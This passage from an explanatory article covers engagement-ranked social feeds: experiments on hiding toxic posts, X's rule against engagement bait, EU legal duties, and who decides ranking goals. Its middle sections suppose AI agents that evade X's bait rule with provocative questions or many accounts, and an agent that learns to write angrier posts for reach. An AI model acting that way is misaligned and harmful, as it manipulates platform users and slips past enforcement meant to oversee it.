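|---|---|
| Hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | Less time spent and fewer advertisements seen |
| Pushing hostile political posts down on X | No significant change in the preprint, somewhat less time in the final paper |
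| The Challenge's five rankers together | 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X |

McCrosky and Stalinski (2025) and two co-authors ran a six-week experiment in 2022 in which 742 people used a browser extension that randomly hid toxic posts and comments. One of the team describes the work in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). People wrote less toxic posts themselves when toxic content was hidden. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity arouses curiosity and that engaging content doesn't always make people better off.

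ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that people in Piccardi's experiment who saw fewer hostile posts gave fewer likes overall but reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. A company that tracked reactions per post viewed would therefore see a small gain.

The extra time on X in the Challenge was about 19 seconds a day, and the researchers don't know why X differed from the other two platforms. They conclude that a company can't assume its current feed earns as much as a healthier one could. But they recorded only desktop use, and time spent is an incomplete guide to advertising income. McCrosky and Stalinski hid posts, which removes more from a feed than reordering it does, and this may explain part of the disagreement.

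### Changing who gets paid

X shares revenue with some people who post there. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced that X would remove users from the programme and refer them for possible suspension if they solicited engagement three or more times. His example was "I'll follow everyone who replies". *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X's AI system, Grok, had become better at spotting such posts. X also improved its detection of copied posts and said it had found 1.5 million of them in one payment cycle. Views of a copied video now earn money for the person who first uploaded it.

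This changes how people are paid but not how posts are ranked. Under the weights published the following month, a predicted reply still counts ten times as much as a like, and more if the two people follow each other. An offer to follow everyone who replies therefore attracts replies now and makes later replies count for more in the ranking.

An agent that isn't in the programme has no payments to lose. If its owner wants to sell a product or promote a candidate, reach is useful even without payment, and suspension is the only real threat. An agent in the programme could attract replies by asking a provocative question instead of requesting them. Someone running twenty accounts could make two blatant requests from each before any reached the limit. The rule does remove the easiest way to make money from bait, though Hutchinson's report gives no figures for its effect on how much bait is posted.

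### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows platforms to rank by engagement, but it places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the serious risks that their services, including their recommender systems, create for society. These include risks to elections, public debate, children and people's mental health. If a platform finds such a risk, it must take reasonable steps to reduce it, such as changing the algorithm. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

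These platforms must also offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling the user. A chronological feed meets this requirement, but so would one that showed everyone the most-liked posts, so the rule limits personalisation more than it limits ranking by engagement.

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users. TikTok can respond or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for other matters, including its paid blue ticks and researchers' access to data.

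The duties apply to the platform, not to an AI agent that posts there or the agent's owner. They affect the agent indirectly, because the platform must consider how fake accounts and automation could exploit its service. A site as small as Moltbook would probably fall below the threshold.

The EU's AI Act applies more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can cover a system that has this effect even if nobody intended it. But a regulator would have to show such harm and connect it to the technique, which would be difficult for an agent that had only learned to write slightly angrier posts.

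### Who decides what is better?

Every alternative to engagement requires someone to choose a goal. Meta chose to ask about interests instead of accuracy or regret. Piccardi and colleagues counted opposition to cooperation between parties as one of their eight harmful attitudes, though a voter may sincerely believe that a compromise would be wrong. That attitude alone doesn't push a post down, because it takes several to do so, but it still counts toward the total.

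Bridging favours what both sides can accept, although it appears more neutral because users supply the votes. Before a cause has wide support, a post defending it may please only one group. The choice of groups also matters. In the transport example, a rule that balances passengers against drivers does nothing for wheelchair users if neither group thinks about them.

Engagement ranking also involves a choice of this kind, since somebody at X decided that a reply was worth ten likes. Letting each user pick a feed would give more people a say in that choice. Members of the Challenge team are building open-source feeds for Bluesky that people can choose or design themselves. Users could still end up with a one-sided view, because people in the Milli audit mostly chose tweets that didn't criticize their own side.
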